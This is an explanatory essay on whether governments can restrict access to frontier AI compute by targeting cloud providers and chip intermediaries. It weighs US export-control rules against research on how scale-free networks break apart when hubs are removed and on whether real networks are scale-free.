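# Cloud providers and chip intermediaries as chokepoints for frontier AI compute: what hub removal in scale-free networks does and does not show

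## What would it mean to control AI compute by acting on hubs?

Compute is the processing power that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use to train and run their models. Frontier compute, the kind used for the most capable models, consists of large clusters of specialised chips that few organisations can afford. This makes compute an attractive point of control for governments that want to influence who builds advanced AI. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that officials can detect and count physical chips and that a supplier can withhold them, which is harder with the other inputs to AI. Since 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China.

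A government can restrict access to AI compute by targeting either the end user, the organisation that trains or runs the models, or an intermediary, a firm between the chip designer and the end user, such as a distributor, server maker, data-centre operator or cloud provider. Network science seems to offer a reason for targeting intermediaries. Physicists found in 2000 that a scale-free network, in which a few members have very many links and most have few, breaks apart when its best-connected members are removed but stays largely connected when members are removed at random. If the market for frontier compute has that shape, a government might achieve more by acting on a handful of large firms than by sanctioning their customers one by one. "Removing" a firm here means denying it supply or service by law, not attacking it physically or through cyberspace.

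### From chip designer to end user

The Nvidia B200 is one of the two kinds of AI chip that probably fill a large data centre in Abilene, Texas. Nvidia designs the chip, and other companies manufacture it. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*, it uses foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs) such as TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. It buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and relies on contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet for assembly, testing and packaging. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then combine the modules with thousands of cheaper components to build servers and racks. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes this stage as much harder to trace than the others because it involves so many components.

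Nvidia's direct customers include distributors, server makers, system integrators, cloud providers and some model developers, and other customers buy through them. The direct buyer is therefore often not the firm that will run the chip. In its *Segment Information* for the year to January 2026, Nvidia estimates that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan came from end customers in the United States and Europe.

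Once a chip is in a data centre, different firms may own it, host it, rent it out and use it. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a profile by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Oracle owns the chips at the Abilene campus and OpenAI uses them. *Unmentioned Stargate partner*, a piece of investor research by Sacra, reports that a third company, Crusoe, builds and co-owns the data centre and leases it to Oracle, which operates it and rents the compute to OpenAI. Crusoe's financiers include Blue Owl Capital and JPMorgan, and TechSpot reported that Crusoe and Blue Owl raised $15 billion in debt and equity. By November 2026 the campus held computing power equal to about a million H100s, the older Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit of comparison.

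These distinctions matter because a legal measure may reach only one of the roles. A ban on selling chips to OpenAI would not by itself affect Abilene, where Oracle buys the chips and OpenAI rents them. Statistics can also mislead by counting only one role. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that the five largest US cloud and data-centre companies, or hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute. That estimate credits rented compute to the cloud company, not to the laboratory that runs its models there, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use.

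Some firms also have more than one role. Google designs its own AI chips and owns a very large number of them, renting some to outside developers such as Anthropic and using others in its own lab, Google DeepMind. Meta owns a great deal of compute and has no cloud business, but it also rents from Google and from CoreWeave, a newer cloud company that specialises in AI. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller AI clouds and rents it out to its own customers. Sorting companies into suppliers, middlemen and users will therefore misclassify several of the most important ones at least some of the time.

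### The chain as a network

A network can represent such overlaps better than a chain can. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) models the AI industry as a graph *G* = (*V*, *E*), where the nodes *V* are organisations and the edges *E* are the links between them. An edge (*u*, *v*) runs from *u* to *v* when *u* provides something that *v* needs, such as chips or computing time. Oracle can therefore be a single node downstream of Nvidia and upstream of OpenAI. The paper also counts investments, partnerships and even competition as edges, but only chip sales, data centre leases and rentals of computing time are relevant to controlling compute.

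A node's degree is its number of edges, and a hub is a node whose degree is far above the network's average. Hubs and intermediaries overlap but are not the same. Nvidia has very many customers but is at the design end of the supply chain, while a small regional distributor is an intermediary with few edges. CoreWeave is a clearer case of both, and in its *2025 Annual Report* it counts nine of the ten leading model providers among the users of its cloud.

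Degree counts a provider's links but not the volume of compute each one carries. CoreWeave reported a little over 850 megawatts of active power across 43 data centres. Oracle has 824 megawatts of computing equipment at Abilene serving one user, OpenAI. A count of edges scores that link as one, the same as a start-up's rental of a single server. Degree also leaves out whether users have alternatives, which determines whether a provider is a chokepoint. A chokepoint is a node, or small set of nodes, that a given user cannot bypass at acceptable cost and in useful time. A provider with hundreds of customers is therefore not a chokepoint for a customer that can move its work elsewhere within a week.

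### Export licences and the Entity List

The main legal instruments come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. An export licence, as the National Law Review explains, is BIS's official permission to export, re-export or transfer an item that the export regulations restrict. The supplier must obtain it. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the intended use. For advanced chips, it can also depend on who owns the buyer. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* that the requirement covers buyers anywhere in the world whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

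A licence requirement can come close to a ban. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell the H20, a data-centre chip, to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The government granted some licences that August, and sales under them came to about $60 million.

The Entity List is BIS's public list of foreign organisations and individuals to which suppliers may not send specified goods without a licence. BIS first published it in 1997 to warn exporters about buyers that might divert goods to weapons programmes, and has since widened the grounds for listing to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) explains the rules that matter for intermediaries. BIS usually reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial.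 The licence requirement applies whether the listed firm is the end user, the purchaser or the forwarding agent. A listing does not automatically cover legally separate subsidiaries. BIS wrote a rule in September 2025 to extend the controls to certain affiliates, but has suspended it until 10 January 2027. The list contains no US persons, so BIS cannot use it against Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle themselves.

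### Three meanings of "removing a hub"

Removing a hub in a simulation means deleting a node and all its edges, but in policy it could mean at least three different measures. To compare them, suppose a cloud provider buys from three suppliers and rents compute to a hundred developers. A government is worried about one of those developers, which also rents from three other providers.

The government could cut the provider off from supply, which would delete its three incoming edges and leave its hundred outgoing ones. The provider would get no new chips, but its existing ones would keep working. Its customers, including the developer the government is worried about, would keep their access until the hardware ages or they need more than the provider has. If the government instead sanctioned only that developer, and every provider complied, the developer would lose all four of its providers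 while the other ninety-nine developers kept their access.

A harsher measure would stop the provider from serving anyone. It would remove all 103 edges, and a hundred developers would have to look for compute elsewhere at the same time. Of the three measures, this is the one that matches the simulations, but it is also the one for which export law has the least direct tool. The closest is an Entity List entry, and its effect depends on the kind of intermediary. A distributor resells what it buys, so a listing that blocks its purchases of controlled chips soon ends its sales of them too, whereas a cloud provider can keep renting out chips it already owns. BIS has some control over those chips, since it stated in May 2025 that a change of end user can count as a transfer even if the chips stay with the provider. However, it tied the licence requirement to knowledge that the resulting AI model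 would serve military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction purposes, which is much narrower than an order to stop serving customers in general.

The mildest measure keeps the provider in business but makes it a gatekeeper that must check customers and report or refuse those the rules exclude. Heim and colleagues proposed this role for cloud companies in 2024, modeled on how airlines verify passengers' identities and banks screen for money laundering. They argued that a provider's billing records and basic technical data would probably be enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute it has used. Finer details, such as what data the customer trains on, would require access to the customer's code and data.

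Part of this proposal now has a counterpart in US law. The BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that the supplier knows will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which US export rules calculate by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operation. Epoch AI's figures for Abilene imply a TPP of nearly 16,000 for one H100, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, less than a thousandth of that campus. Data centres that already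 served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", so those that fail as gatekeepers may lose their supply of chips.

In graph terms, gatekeeping removes selected edges but keeps the hub. In the invented example, the developer of concern loses one of its four providers. A sanction on the developer that all four obeyed would cut it off from all of them, and gatekeeping would match that only if the other three providers took on the same duty. Any advantage of gatekeeping would have to come from enforcement. A cloud provider can see who logs in and how much they use, whereas a ban on shipping goods to a developer may not cover compute that the developer rents remotely.

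### The argument in premises

The case for acting on hubs runs as follows.

1. The market for frontier compute is a scale-free network.
2. Removing the hubs of a scale-free network fragments it.
3. In the compute market, fragmentation means that users lose access to compute.
4. Users do not replace the lost connections in useful time.
5. Governments can in fact remove the hubs.
6. Therefore, acting on hubs disrupts access to compute more than sanctioning end users does.

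Only the second premise is a result of network science. The others concern companies, contracts, hardware and law, and any of them could be false even if the second is true. The argument is therefore an analogy that needs testing, and it applies to compute only to the extent that the market shares the features that made the simulated networks break.

The argument also needs "remove" to mean the same thing in every premise. Simulations that delete whole nodes support the second premise if removing a provider means that it stops serving everyone. The fifth premise is easiest to defend if the provider only turns some customers away. On their most plausible readings, then, the two premises describe different policies, and someone can accept both without accepting that they hold for any one policy.

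The conclusion compares acting on hubs with sanctioning end users, but none of the five premises covers what happens when a government sanctions end users. That half of the comparison relies on the finding that random deletions do little harm, and it treats sanctioned end users as randomly chosen nodes. But governments pick their targets, and some end users are very large. The comparison also depends on whose access is counted. Closing a big cloud provider might remove more access in total than sanctioning any single developer, but most of the loss could fall on customers no government wanted to stop.

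## What do the removal experiments on scale-free networks show?

The claim that a scale-free network falls apart without its hubs comes from computer simulations in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000). The three physicists deleted nodes from artificial networks and from maps of the Internet and the World Wide Web, and measured how well the remaining nodes stayed connected.

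### Random and targeted removal

The experiments started with two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. Each link has two ends, so the average degree, or number of links per node, was four in both. The networks differed only in how the links were distributed among the nodes.

One network was a random graph, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link. Most of its nodes have close to four links, and almost none have very many. The other was a scale-free network that grew one node at a time. Each new node linked to existing nodes with a probability proportional to their degree, the number of links they already had, so a node with twenty links was ten times as likely to gain another as a node with two. As a result, the share of nodes with degree *k* falls roughly as 1/*k*³. Most nodes end up with two or three links, and a few have very many.

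Albert and colleagues then deleted nodes from each network, either at random or in order of degree, starting with the best-connected. They tracked the average shortest path, the number of links on the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs. They also measured the largest cluster, the biggest group of nodes that can all reach one another. The critical fraction is the share of deleted nodes at which that cluster breaks apart.

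In the scale-free network, deleting 500 nodes at random (5 per cent) left the average path length unchanged, while deleting the 500 best-connected nodes doubled it. In the random graph, paths lengthened gradually and the order of deletion made little difference. *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks* repeated the comparison using a related measure of how directly nodes can reach each other. Removing the best-connected 2 per cent of nodes cut the scale-free network's score from 0.24 to 0.12.

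Removing the best-connected 18 per cent of nodes broke the scale-free network's largest cluster into fragments of at most about 100 nodes. Removing 18 per cent at random left about 8,000 of the 8,200 surviving nodes in a single cluster. Even after random removal of 45 per cent, a large cluster remained and no broken-off piece had more than 11 nodes. Networks of 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 nodes gave the same curves, so within that range the fraction of best-connected nodes whose removal breaks up the largest cluster does not depend on network size.

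The team then tested maps of the Internet and the web. Their Internet map had 6,209 nodes, each itself a computer network, and 12,200 links. Randomly deleting 2.5 per cent of the nodes had no effect on path length, but deleting the most connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled it, and the map broke into fragments when about 3 per cent were deleted this way. Their web sample had 325,729 pages, ranked by number of outgoing links, and it broke up when the top 6.7 per cent were deleted.

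| Network | Nodes | Critical fraction, best-connected first | Nodes deleted by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free model | 10,000 | 0.18 | 1,800 |
| Internet map | 6,209 | 0.03 | about 186 |
| Web sample | 325,729 | 0.067 | about 21,800 |

In their abstract, Albert and colleagues describe removing "a few nodes", which is fair as a proportion but misleading as a count. In the scale-free model, many of the 1,800 nodes are not hubs in any ordinary sense. The 1/*k*³ distribution implies that the 1,800th node on the list started with about five links, against an average of four. Barabási explains in his textbook *Network Science* that removing one hub is unlikely to fragment a network, because the remaining hubs can still hold it together.

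A government would have to remove about 180 firms to fragment a compute market of 1,000 if the market behaved like the scale-free model, or about 30 if it behaved like the Internet map. Both numbers are far larger than the handful of chip and cloud companies that the policy argument is about.

### Why losing hubs breaks a network

The explanation comes from percolation theory, the branch of statistical physics that studies when scattered local connections join up into one large cluster.

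A randomly chosen link is ten times as likely to lead to a node with ten links as to a node with one, so nodes reached by following links have more links than average. Their expected degree, or number of links, is *K*, the mean of the squared degree divided by the mean degree. One of those links has already been followed, which leaves *K* − 1 new ones on average. The cluster keeps growing only if that number is above one, so a large cluster exists only if *K* is greater than 2. Below that threshold, the search soon runs out of nodes. This is the Molloy-Reed condition, and it holds for randomly wired networks in which loops are rare enough to ignore.

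Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, used this reasoning to work out what random deletion does. If a fraction *f* of the nodes has gone, each onward link leads to a surviving node with probability 1 − *f*. The number of usable onward links drops to (1 − *f*)(*K* − 1), and the cluster collapses when this reaches one. The critical fraction is therefore

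*f*c = 1 − 1/(*K* − 1)

The degrees of a random graph follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If the mean degree is 4, the mean squared degree is 4² + 4 = 20, so *K* is 20/4 = 5. The critical fraction is then 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, so three quarters of the nodes must be removed before the graph disintegrates.

In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with degree *k* falls as 1/*k*ᵞ, where the exponent γ is a constant. When γ is 3 or less, the biggest hubs dominate the mean squared degree, which keeps growing as the network gets larger. *K* grows with it, and the critical fraction approaches 1. *Network Science* gives a *K* of 37.91 for a map of 192,244 Internet routers, which implies that about 97 per cent of the routers would have to fail at random before the network broke apart. Random failures mostly hit small nodes because there are so many of them, and the hubs keep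 the remaining nodes connected.

*Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (2001), by the same group, describes two ways in which targeted removal differs from random removal. It lowers the maximum degree, which shrinks *K*, and it strips the surviving nodes of their links to the deleted hubs. The second effect is large because hubs have a disproportionate share of the links. The best-connected fraction *f* of the nodes accounts for a share of all link ends equal to *f* raised to the power (γ − 2)/(γ − 1). With γ at 2.5, about the Internet's value, that power is one third, so the top 1 per cent of nodes account for about 22 per cent of link ends, compared with about 1 per cent for nodes chosen at random.

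Cohen and colleagues treated an attack as random removal of this larger share of links from a network whose biggest nodes have already gone. Let *m* be the smallest degree in the network and *x* the largest surviving degree divided by *m*. The network then collapses when

*x*²⁻ᵞ − 2 = [(2 − γ)/(3 − γ)] · *m* · (*x*³⁻ᵞ − 1)

and the critical fraction is *x*¹⁻ᵞ. In general the equation needs a computer, but at γ = 2.5 and *m* = 1 it reduces to √*x* + 1/√*x* = 3. The solution is an *x* of about 6.9 and a critical fraction of 5.6 per cent.

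Even this figure is too high. The derivation treats degree as a continuous quantity, and Dorogovtsev and Mendes objected in their *Comment on "Breakdown of the Internet under Intentional Attack"* that this seriously overestimates how much damage scale-free networks can take. Their exact version multiplies *k*(*k* − 1) by the share of nodes with degree *k* and adds up the results for all degrees that survive the attack. The network collapses when the total falls to the original mean degree. With γ at 2.5 and a minimum of one link per node, the critical fraction is about 1.8 per cent, a third of the earlier estimate.

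Dorogovtsev and Mendes attributed the gap to dead ends, nodes with a single link, which the continuous version does not count properly. The critical fraction is very sensitive to them. If every node has at least two links and γ is still 2.5, the exact equation gives about 14 per cent instead of 1.8. Dead ends may also help explain why the Internet map broke apart at 3 per cent and the scale-free model, in which every new node arrived with two links, at 18. For compute, the number of dead ends could matter more than the shape of the degree distribution, because a customer with only one provider is a dead end.

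For the two artificial networks of 2000, the exact equation puts the critical fraction under targeted removal at about 0.17 for the scale-free network and 0.36 for the random graph. Albert and colleagues measured 0.18 for the scale-free network, which is very close, but the preprint of their paper gives about 0.28 for the random graph. It also shows little difference between targeted and random removal for that graph, although theory gives 0.75 for random removal. *Nature*, which had published the paper, printed an *Erratum* (2001) to it the following January. A later review by Albert and Barabási, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, reports that the random graph breaks apart much sooner under targeted than under random removal, as the theory predicts, so the 0.28 is best ignored.

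Even in a random graph, targeting the most connected nodes roughly halves the number that must be removed to fragment the network, compared with removing nodes at random. The difference is much larger in the scale-free network, where the share that must be removed falls from nearly all of the nodes to about a sixth.

Whether such a network counts as fragile depends partly on whether one looks at the share of nodes that must be removed or at how few links some of those nodes have. Callaway, Newman and colleagues (2000), in *Network robustness and fragility*, calculated that with an exponent of 2.7, removing just 1 per cent of nodes destroys the large cluster. But that 1 per cent has to include every node with more than about ten links. Removing only the largest hubs, and leaving the nodes with twenty or thirty links in place, would not destroy the cluster.

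### Why the degree distribution is not enough

All of these formulas assume random wiring, meaning that chance alone decides which nodes link up once their degrees are fixed. Real networks have more structure, and their tolerance of hub removal varies widely. *Network Science* gives critical fractions for ten of them, where the critical fraction is the share of nodes removed when the largest cluster first drops below 1 per cent of its original size. When nodes are removed in order of degree, highest first, the critical fraction is 0.04 for an email network and 0.06 for a network of protein interactions, but 0.55 for a network of film actors and 0.76 for a network of scientific citations. Nodes in the last two networks have very many links on average, so many routes remain after the hubs are removed.

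The power grid in the same list has a critical fraction of 0.20, the same as a network of mobile phone calls, even though the grid's degree distribution does not follow a power law. A low critical fraction therefore does not prove that a network is scale-free. The figures also depend on how a network is mapped. The Internet's critical fraction in this list is 0.16, five times the value from 2000, because the textbook maps individual routers and the earlier study mapped whole networks.

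The most direct challenge came from Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "Robust Yet Fragile" Nature of the Internet*. They built networks with the same degree distribution but different wiring, and showed that some of them tolerate the loss of their hubs. The effect of losing a hub depends on where it is in the network. An Internet provider can put a router with many links at the edge of its network, where it gathers slow connections from households, and carry most of its traffic through a core of routers with a few very fast links each. Removing the high-degree router then cuts off the households behind it and hardly anyone else. A news report on the work, *Another view of the Internet's fragility* (2005), adds that the team found that the router-level Internet lacks most of the characteristics scale-free models predict.

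This undermines predictions of collapse based only on a list of degrees, but it does not overturn the simulation of 2000, which used links between whole networks and removed them as described. A cloud provider with thousands of small customers could be like the router at the edge, whose loss is serious for those customers and barely noticeable to everyone else. We could not tell which kind of network compute is just from knowing that it has hubs, or even that its degrees follow a power law, which is a separate statistical question.

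Later work supports this. In an example in *Network Science*, six nodes are linked only to a hub, so removing the hub isolates all six. Adding links among the six doubles the number of links in the network, and the six nodes then stay connected when the hub is removed, although the hub has as many links as before. *Onion-like networks are both robust and resilient* reports that networks keeping a power-law degree distribution tolerate hub removal best when nodes of similar degree tend to link to one another, with the hubs in a core and the smaller nodes in rings around it.

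*Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* examined failures that spread through overload, comparing three maps of the Internet with altered versions of the same networks. The degree distribution alone did not determine how well a network withstood these failures. It also mattered whether a node's neighbours link to each other, whether the best-connected nodes are densely linked to one another and whether the network divides into communities.

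### Better targets than the biggest hubs

If structure matters, ranking nodes by degree may pick the wrong ones. Holme, Kim and colleagues (2002), in *Attack vulnerability of complex networks*, compared degree with betweenness, which measures how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through a given node. A node with only two links can have high betweenness if it is the only bridge between two halves of a network. They tried both rankings on two real networks and four artificial ones, once with the ranking fixed at the start and once with it recalculated after every deletion.

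Recalculating the ranking usually did more damage, because the network changes as nodes disappear and a node that mattered at the start may no longer matter. Neither degree nor betweenness was consistently more damaging. Removal by betweenness did more harm in a network of 2,010 physicists linked by co-authorship. The two did about equal harm in a map of 2,210 computer networks, where the nodes with the most links also tended to lie on the most paths. In the scale-free model, the differences were small in the early stages of removal, which is when a policy would operate. Degree did worst in a small-world network, which has mostly local links and a few long shortcuts. Once about a quarter of that network's nodes had gone, removal by recalculated degree was the least harmful of the four methods.

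Betweenness has done better in a comparison that covered more real-world networks. In *Efficiency of attack strategies on complex model and real-world networks* (2013), removal by betweenness was the most efficient strategy in every real network tested, except an email network when the ranking was not recalculated during the attack.

Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, looked for the smallest set of nodes whose removal destroys the large cluster. They score each node by its "collective influence", which depends on its own degree and the degrees of nodes a set distance away. When that distance is one link, the score is the node's degree minus one, multiplied by the sum of its neighbours' degrees after subtracting one from each. A node with three neighbours that have 50 links each scores 2 × (3 × 49) = 294, while a hub with 50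 neighbours that have no other links scores 49 × 0 = 0. They found that removing the highest-scoring nodes first destroys the cluster with fewer removals than the other strategies they tried, and that low-degree nodes surrounded by hubs often outrank the hubs. The mathematics behind the method is exact only for random networks with few short loops, though they expected the method to work for real networks if loops are not too dense.

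In the compute supply chain, a ranking by degree would miss a foundry with a modest number of customers, including Nvidia. Removing the hub that scores zero does little to the large cluster, but it leaves 50 nodes with no links. If those nodes were developers renting from a single cloud provider, all of them would lose their compute. The best target for breaking up a network can therefore be a poor target for depriving particular users, and vice versa.

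### What the simulations assume

The experiments answer a narrow question about connectivity, and they do so under conditions that a government acting on real firms would not meet.

- The network is static. Deleted nodes stay deleted, nobody repairs or replaces a link, and no new node enters. Holme and colleagues themselves doubted how well their results apply to social networks, because an organisation under attack would probably change its structure to protect itself.
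- Surviving nodes have unlimited capacity. Albert and Barabási point out in their review that losing a major router can redirect traffic to others that cannot handle it, which causes further failures.
- Links have no direction. A path from a chip designer to a developer counts the same as the reverse, although chips and computing time flow only one way. The web sample is a partial exception, because hyperlinks do have a direction, but Albert and Barabási note that a directed network has no unique division into clusters.
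- All links have equal weight. *Attack Vulnerability of Complex Networks in Center-Based Strategies* (2017) cites work suggesting that this can be misleading when links differ in strength, as they do in the compute market.
- Every deletion costs the same. Removing the largest hub takes one step, like removing the smallest node, whereas cutting off Microsoft by law would be vastly more expensive than cutting off a small reseller.
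- The attacker has a complete and accurate list of degrees.

The last of these matters less than it appears to. *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies* models an attacker with imperfect information in a network with an exponent of 2.5. If the attacker can identify the top 1 per cent of nodes with a probability of only 0.2, the critical fraction falls from about 1, its value for random removal, to about 0.25. A government with a rough idea of who the big providers are would do much better than chance, but it would still have to remove about a quarter of the network.

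The other assumptions bias the result in different directions. Ignoring repair and replacement makes hub removal look more effective than it would be in a market, while ignoring overload makes it look less effective, because a removed provider's customers might overload the remaining ones. Kusunoki and Hayashi (2024), in *Investigating stronger tolerant network against cascading failures*, found that networks with a narrower spread of degrees, which already hold together better when nodes disappear, also better resist failures that spread through overload. The vulnerability of scale-free networks therefore does not result only from ignoring overload.

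The experiments also count two nodes as connected if any chain of links joins them, however long the chain is and whatever it carries. A developer could therefore remain in the largest cluster through a link to a supplier that has no chips to spare. Conversely, a developer could end up in a small cluster that has broken away and still have access to compute, because the data centre it rents is in the same cluster.

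Ecologists have used a measure that is closer to supply than cluster size is, and so more relevant to compute. Albert and Barabási describe simulations in which Solé and Montoya deleted species from food webs and counted secondary extinctions, the species cut off because the ones they depended on had gone. Under random deletion, the rate of secondary extinction stayed below 10 per cent even after many species had gone. When the best-connected species were deleted first, the rate reached 100 per cent in one web, from Silwood Park in England, after about 16 per cent of species had been deleted. However, the simulations did not allow animals to switch to new prey.

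## Is the market for frontier compute a scale-free network?

The argument for acting on hubs assumes that the market for frontier compute is a scale-free network. The usual evidence, that a few companies own most of the chips, shows only that the market is concentrated. Being scale-free is a more specific property, and a market can have either one without the other.

### Concentration and scale-free structure

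Concentration describes how unevenly firms share a market. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. With shares in per cent, it runs from near zero to 10,000 for a monopoly, and US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. With shares as fractions, it runs from near zero to one, and dividing one by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. A market with an HHI of 0.25, or 2,500 on the percentage scale, is as concentrated as one with four equal firms.

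A power law, by contrast, describes the shape of the whole degree distribution. If five cloud providers split a market equally and all serve the same hundred developers, the HHI is 2,000, which counts as highly concentrated. But each provider has a hundred links and each developer has five, so the network has only two degrees, which is nothing like a power law. A government could remove four of the providers without disconnecting any developer, but removing the fifth would isolate them all.

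By contrast, the scale-free model from the experiments of 2000 is not concentrated at all by a competition authority's standards. If a node's "market share" is its share of all link ends, the model's 10,000 nodes have an HHI of about 0.0003, the same as a market of more than 3,000 equal firms.

### How to test for a power law

For years, researchers plotted degree distributions on logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line, and judged by eye whether the data fit one. But other distributions also look nearly straight on these axes. The most important is the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve. Networks with this distribution also have hubs, but they are not scale-free.

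Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied a stricter procedure to 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport, information and social life. For each degree distribution, they did the following:

1. They chose the minimum degree above which a power law fits best, and estimated the exponent from the nodes above it. Small nodes therefore could not spoil the fit.
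2. They calculated *p*, the probability that data from a true power law would fit as badly as the real data did. If *p* was below 0.1, they rejected the power law.
3. They compared the power law with four alternatives on the same nodes, using the difference in log-likelihood, *R* = *L*(power law) − *L*(alternative). A positive *R* favours the power law, but only if it is far enough from zero to be unlikely to result from chance.

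A network whose links have directions or weights has several degree distributions, such as one for incoming links and one for outgoing links. Each network's grade depends on how many of its distributions pass.

| Grade | Requirement | Share of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Not scale free | Meets none of the requirements below | 49% |
| Super-weak | No alternative fits better, for at least half of the distributions | 46% |
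| Weakest | Power law is plausible, for at least half | 29% |
| Weak | As "weakest", with at least 50 nodes in the power-law range | 19% |
| Strong | As "weak" and "super-weak", with an exponent between 2 and 3 for at least half | 10% |
| Strongest | As "strong", but for at least 90% of the distributions, with no better alternative for at least 95% | 4% |

The grades overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. The log-normal fit better than the power law in 48 per cent of the networks and worse in 12 per cent, with the rest undecided. Even the exponential distribution, which has a thin tail and so no very large hubs, fit better than the power law in 41 per cent and worse in 33 per cent. Social networks were at best weakly scale-free, while a handful of technological and biological networks met the strong criteria. The study did not treat supply chains as a separate category,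 so it gives no direct estimate for markets like compute. It does suggest that it is safer to assume an untested network is not scale-free in the strict sense.

Defenders of the concept object to the standard of proof because, as Holme (2019) explains in *Rare and everywhere*, they strictly define the property only for infinitely large networks. In their view, a real network is scale-free if its degree distribution would approach a power law as it kept growing in the same way, so failing a test at its present size means little. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) supports this view with a method from the physics of phase transitions. It uses random subsets of nodes to make smaller versions of each network, and finds that in many networks the degree distributions at different sizes follow a common scaling rule. It also warns that standard tests can wrongly reject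 a power law when the degrees of linked nodes are correlated.

Incomplete data are another difficulty. *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) cites a finding by Stumpf, Wiuf and May that a sample of a scale-free network is not itself strictly scale-free. Many compute contracts are private, so any map of the market is a sample, and a failed test would not settle whether the whole market is scale-free.

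These objections are serious for a theory of how networks grow, but they matter less to a government, which would be acting on the firms that exist today and not on an infinitely large market. The formulas for fragmentation require a large mean squared degree, which a log-normal network can have too, and not an exact power law. Holme similarly thinks that whether a distribution has a heavy tail matters far more than whether a power law fits it. The hub argument could therefore hold without its first premise as worded, provided that the compute market has a heavy tail of well-connected firms and the right pattern of connections.

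### Too few suppliers to tell

The supply side has hardly enough firms to test for a power law. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, five hyperscalers own most of the chips, and there are at least dozens of "neoclouds", smaller clouds that specialise in AI. Broido and Clauset required at least 50 nodes in the power-law range for even "weak" evidence of a scale-free network, which they called a fairly undemanding way to avoid fitting noise. About a third of the networks in which a power law was plausible had fewer than 50.

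With so few firms, a test has little power to reject any candidate distribution, so passing it is weak evidence. The exponent is also very uncertain, with a standard error of roughly (α − 1)/√*n*, where α is the fitted exponent and *n* the number of nodes in the power-law range. For 25 suppliers and a fitted exponent of 2.5, the standard error is 0.3 and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.9 to 3.1. That interval includes 3, the threshold for near-immunity to random removal, so data on 25 suppliers would not show which side of the threshold the market is on.

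Adding the customers would raise the number of nodes into the thousands, but it would mix the number of customers per provider with the number of providers per customer. A directed test would have to separate the two, and the tail of the customers-per-provider distribution would still contain only as many nodes as there are large suppliers.

### A map built from news reports

Cen and colleagues get around the shortage of suppliers by mapping the whole AI industry. They started with 36 model providers, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and ran monthly Google searches for news of each one's deals and partnerships since November 2022. They used a language model, run twice on every page, to extract the pairs of organisations that the page linked, with the type and direction of each relationship. They then merged different names for the same company, dropped organisations that appeared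 fewer than three times, and counted repeated reports of one relationship in the same month as a single edge.

The team built a graph of 4,520 organisations and 37,472 edges from more than 13,000 documents. They then checked 50 randomly chosen relationships against their sources. They confirmed 45, found one with the wrong status and could not check the other four.

The part of the map that covers chips, hardware and computing power has 740 companies and is the most concentrated of the parts measured. Its Gini coefficient is 0.881, on a scale from 0 (all companies have equally many ties) to 1 (one company has all the ties). The 74 best-connected companies, a tenth of the total, hold 85.5 per cent of the ties. The HHI is 0.054, equivalent to about 18 firms with equal shares.

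The distribution of ties is far more uneven than in the scale-free model of 2000, in which the best-connected tenth of nodes had about a third of all link ends. But this unevenness does not show that the degrees follow a power law. If degree is treated as continuous, a power law with an exponent of about 2.07 and a log-normal distribution with a log standard deviation of 2.34 both give the top tenth 85.5 per cent of the ties. Their Gini coefficients are 0.87 and 0.90 respectively. The measured value of 0.881 is between the two, so both distributions fit the summary figures about equally well.

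Deciding between them would require a test on all 740 degrees. Cen and colleagues did not run one, so the first premise is untested. They also did not simulate removing any company. Their data are public, so other researchers could do both.

Even a proper test would partly measure news coverage. The searches looked for 36 named organisations, so they found many of those organisations' ties and far fewer of the ties between everyone else. That alone can make the 36 look like hubs. The searches were also in English, run from San Francisco, and limited to public pages, which leaves out private contracts.

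The edges also count monthly reports, not chips. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together as investor and investee in 48 different months, as partners in 47 and as supplier and customer in 39. That pair therefore accounts for at least 134 edges, while a large supply contract reported only once accounts for one. Cen and colleagues expect that concentration would be higher if they weighted companies by revenue instead of by the number of reported relationships.

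### Different measures, different hubs

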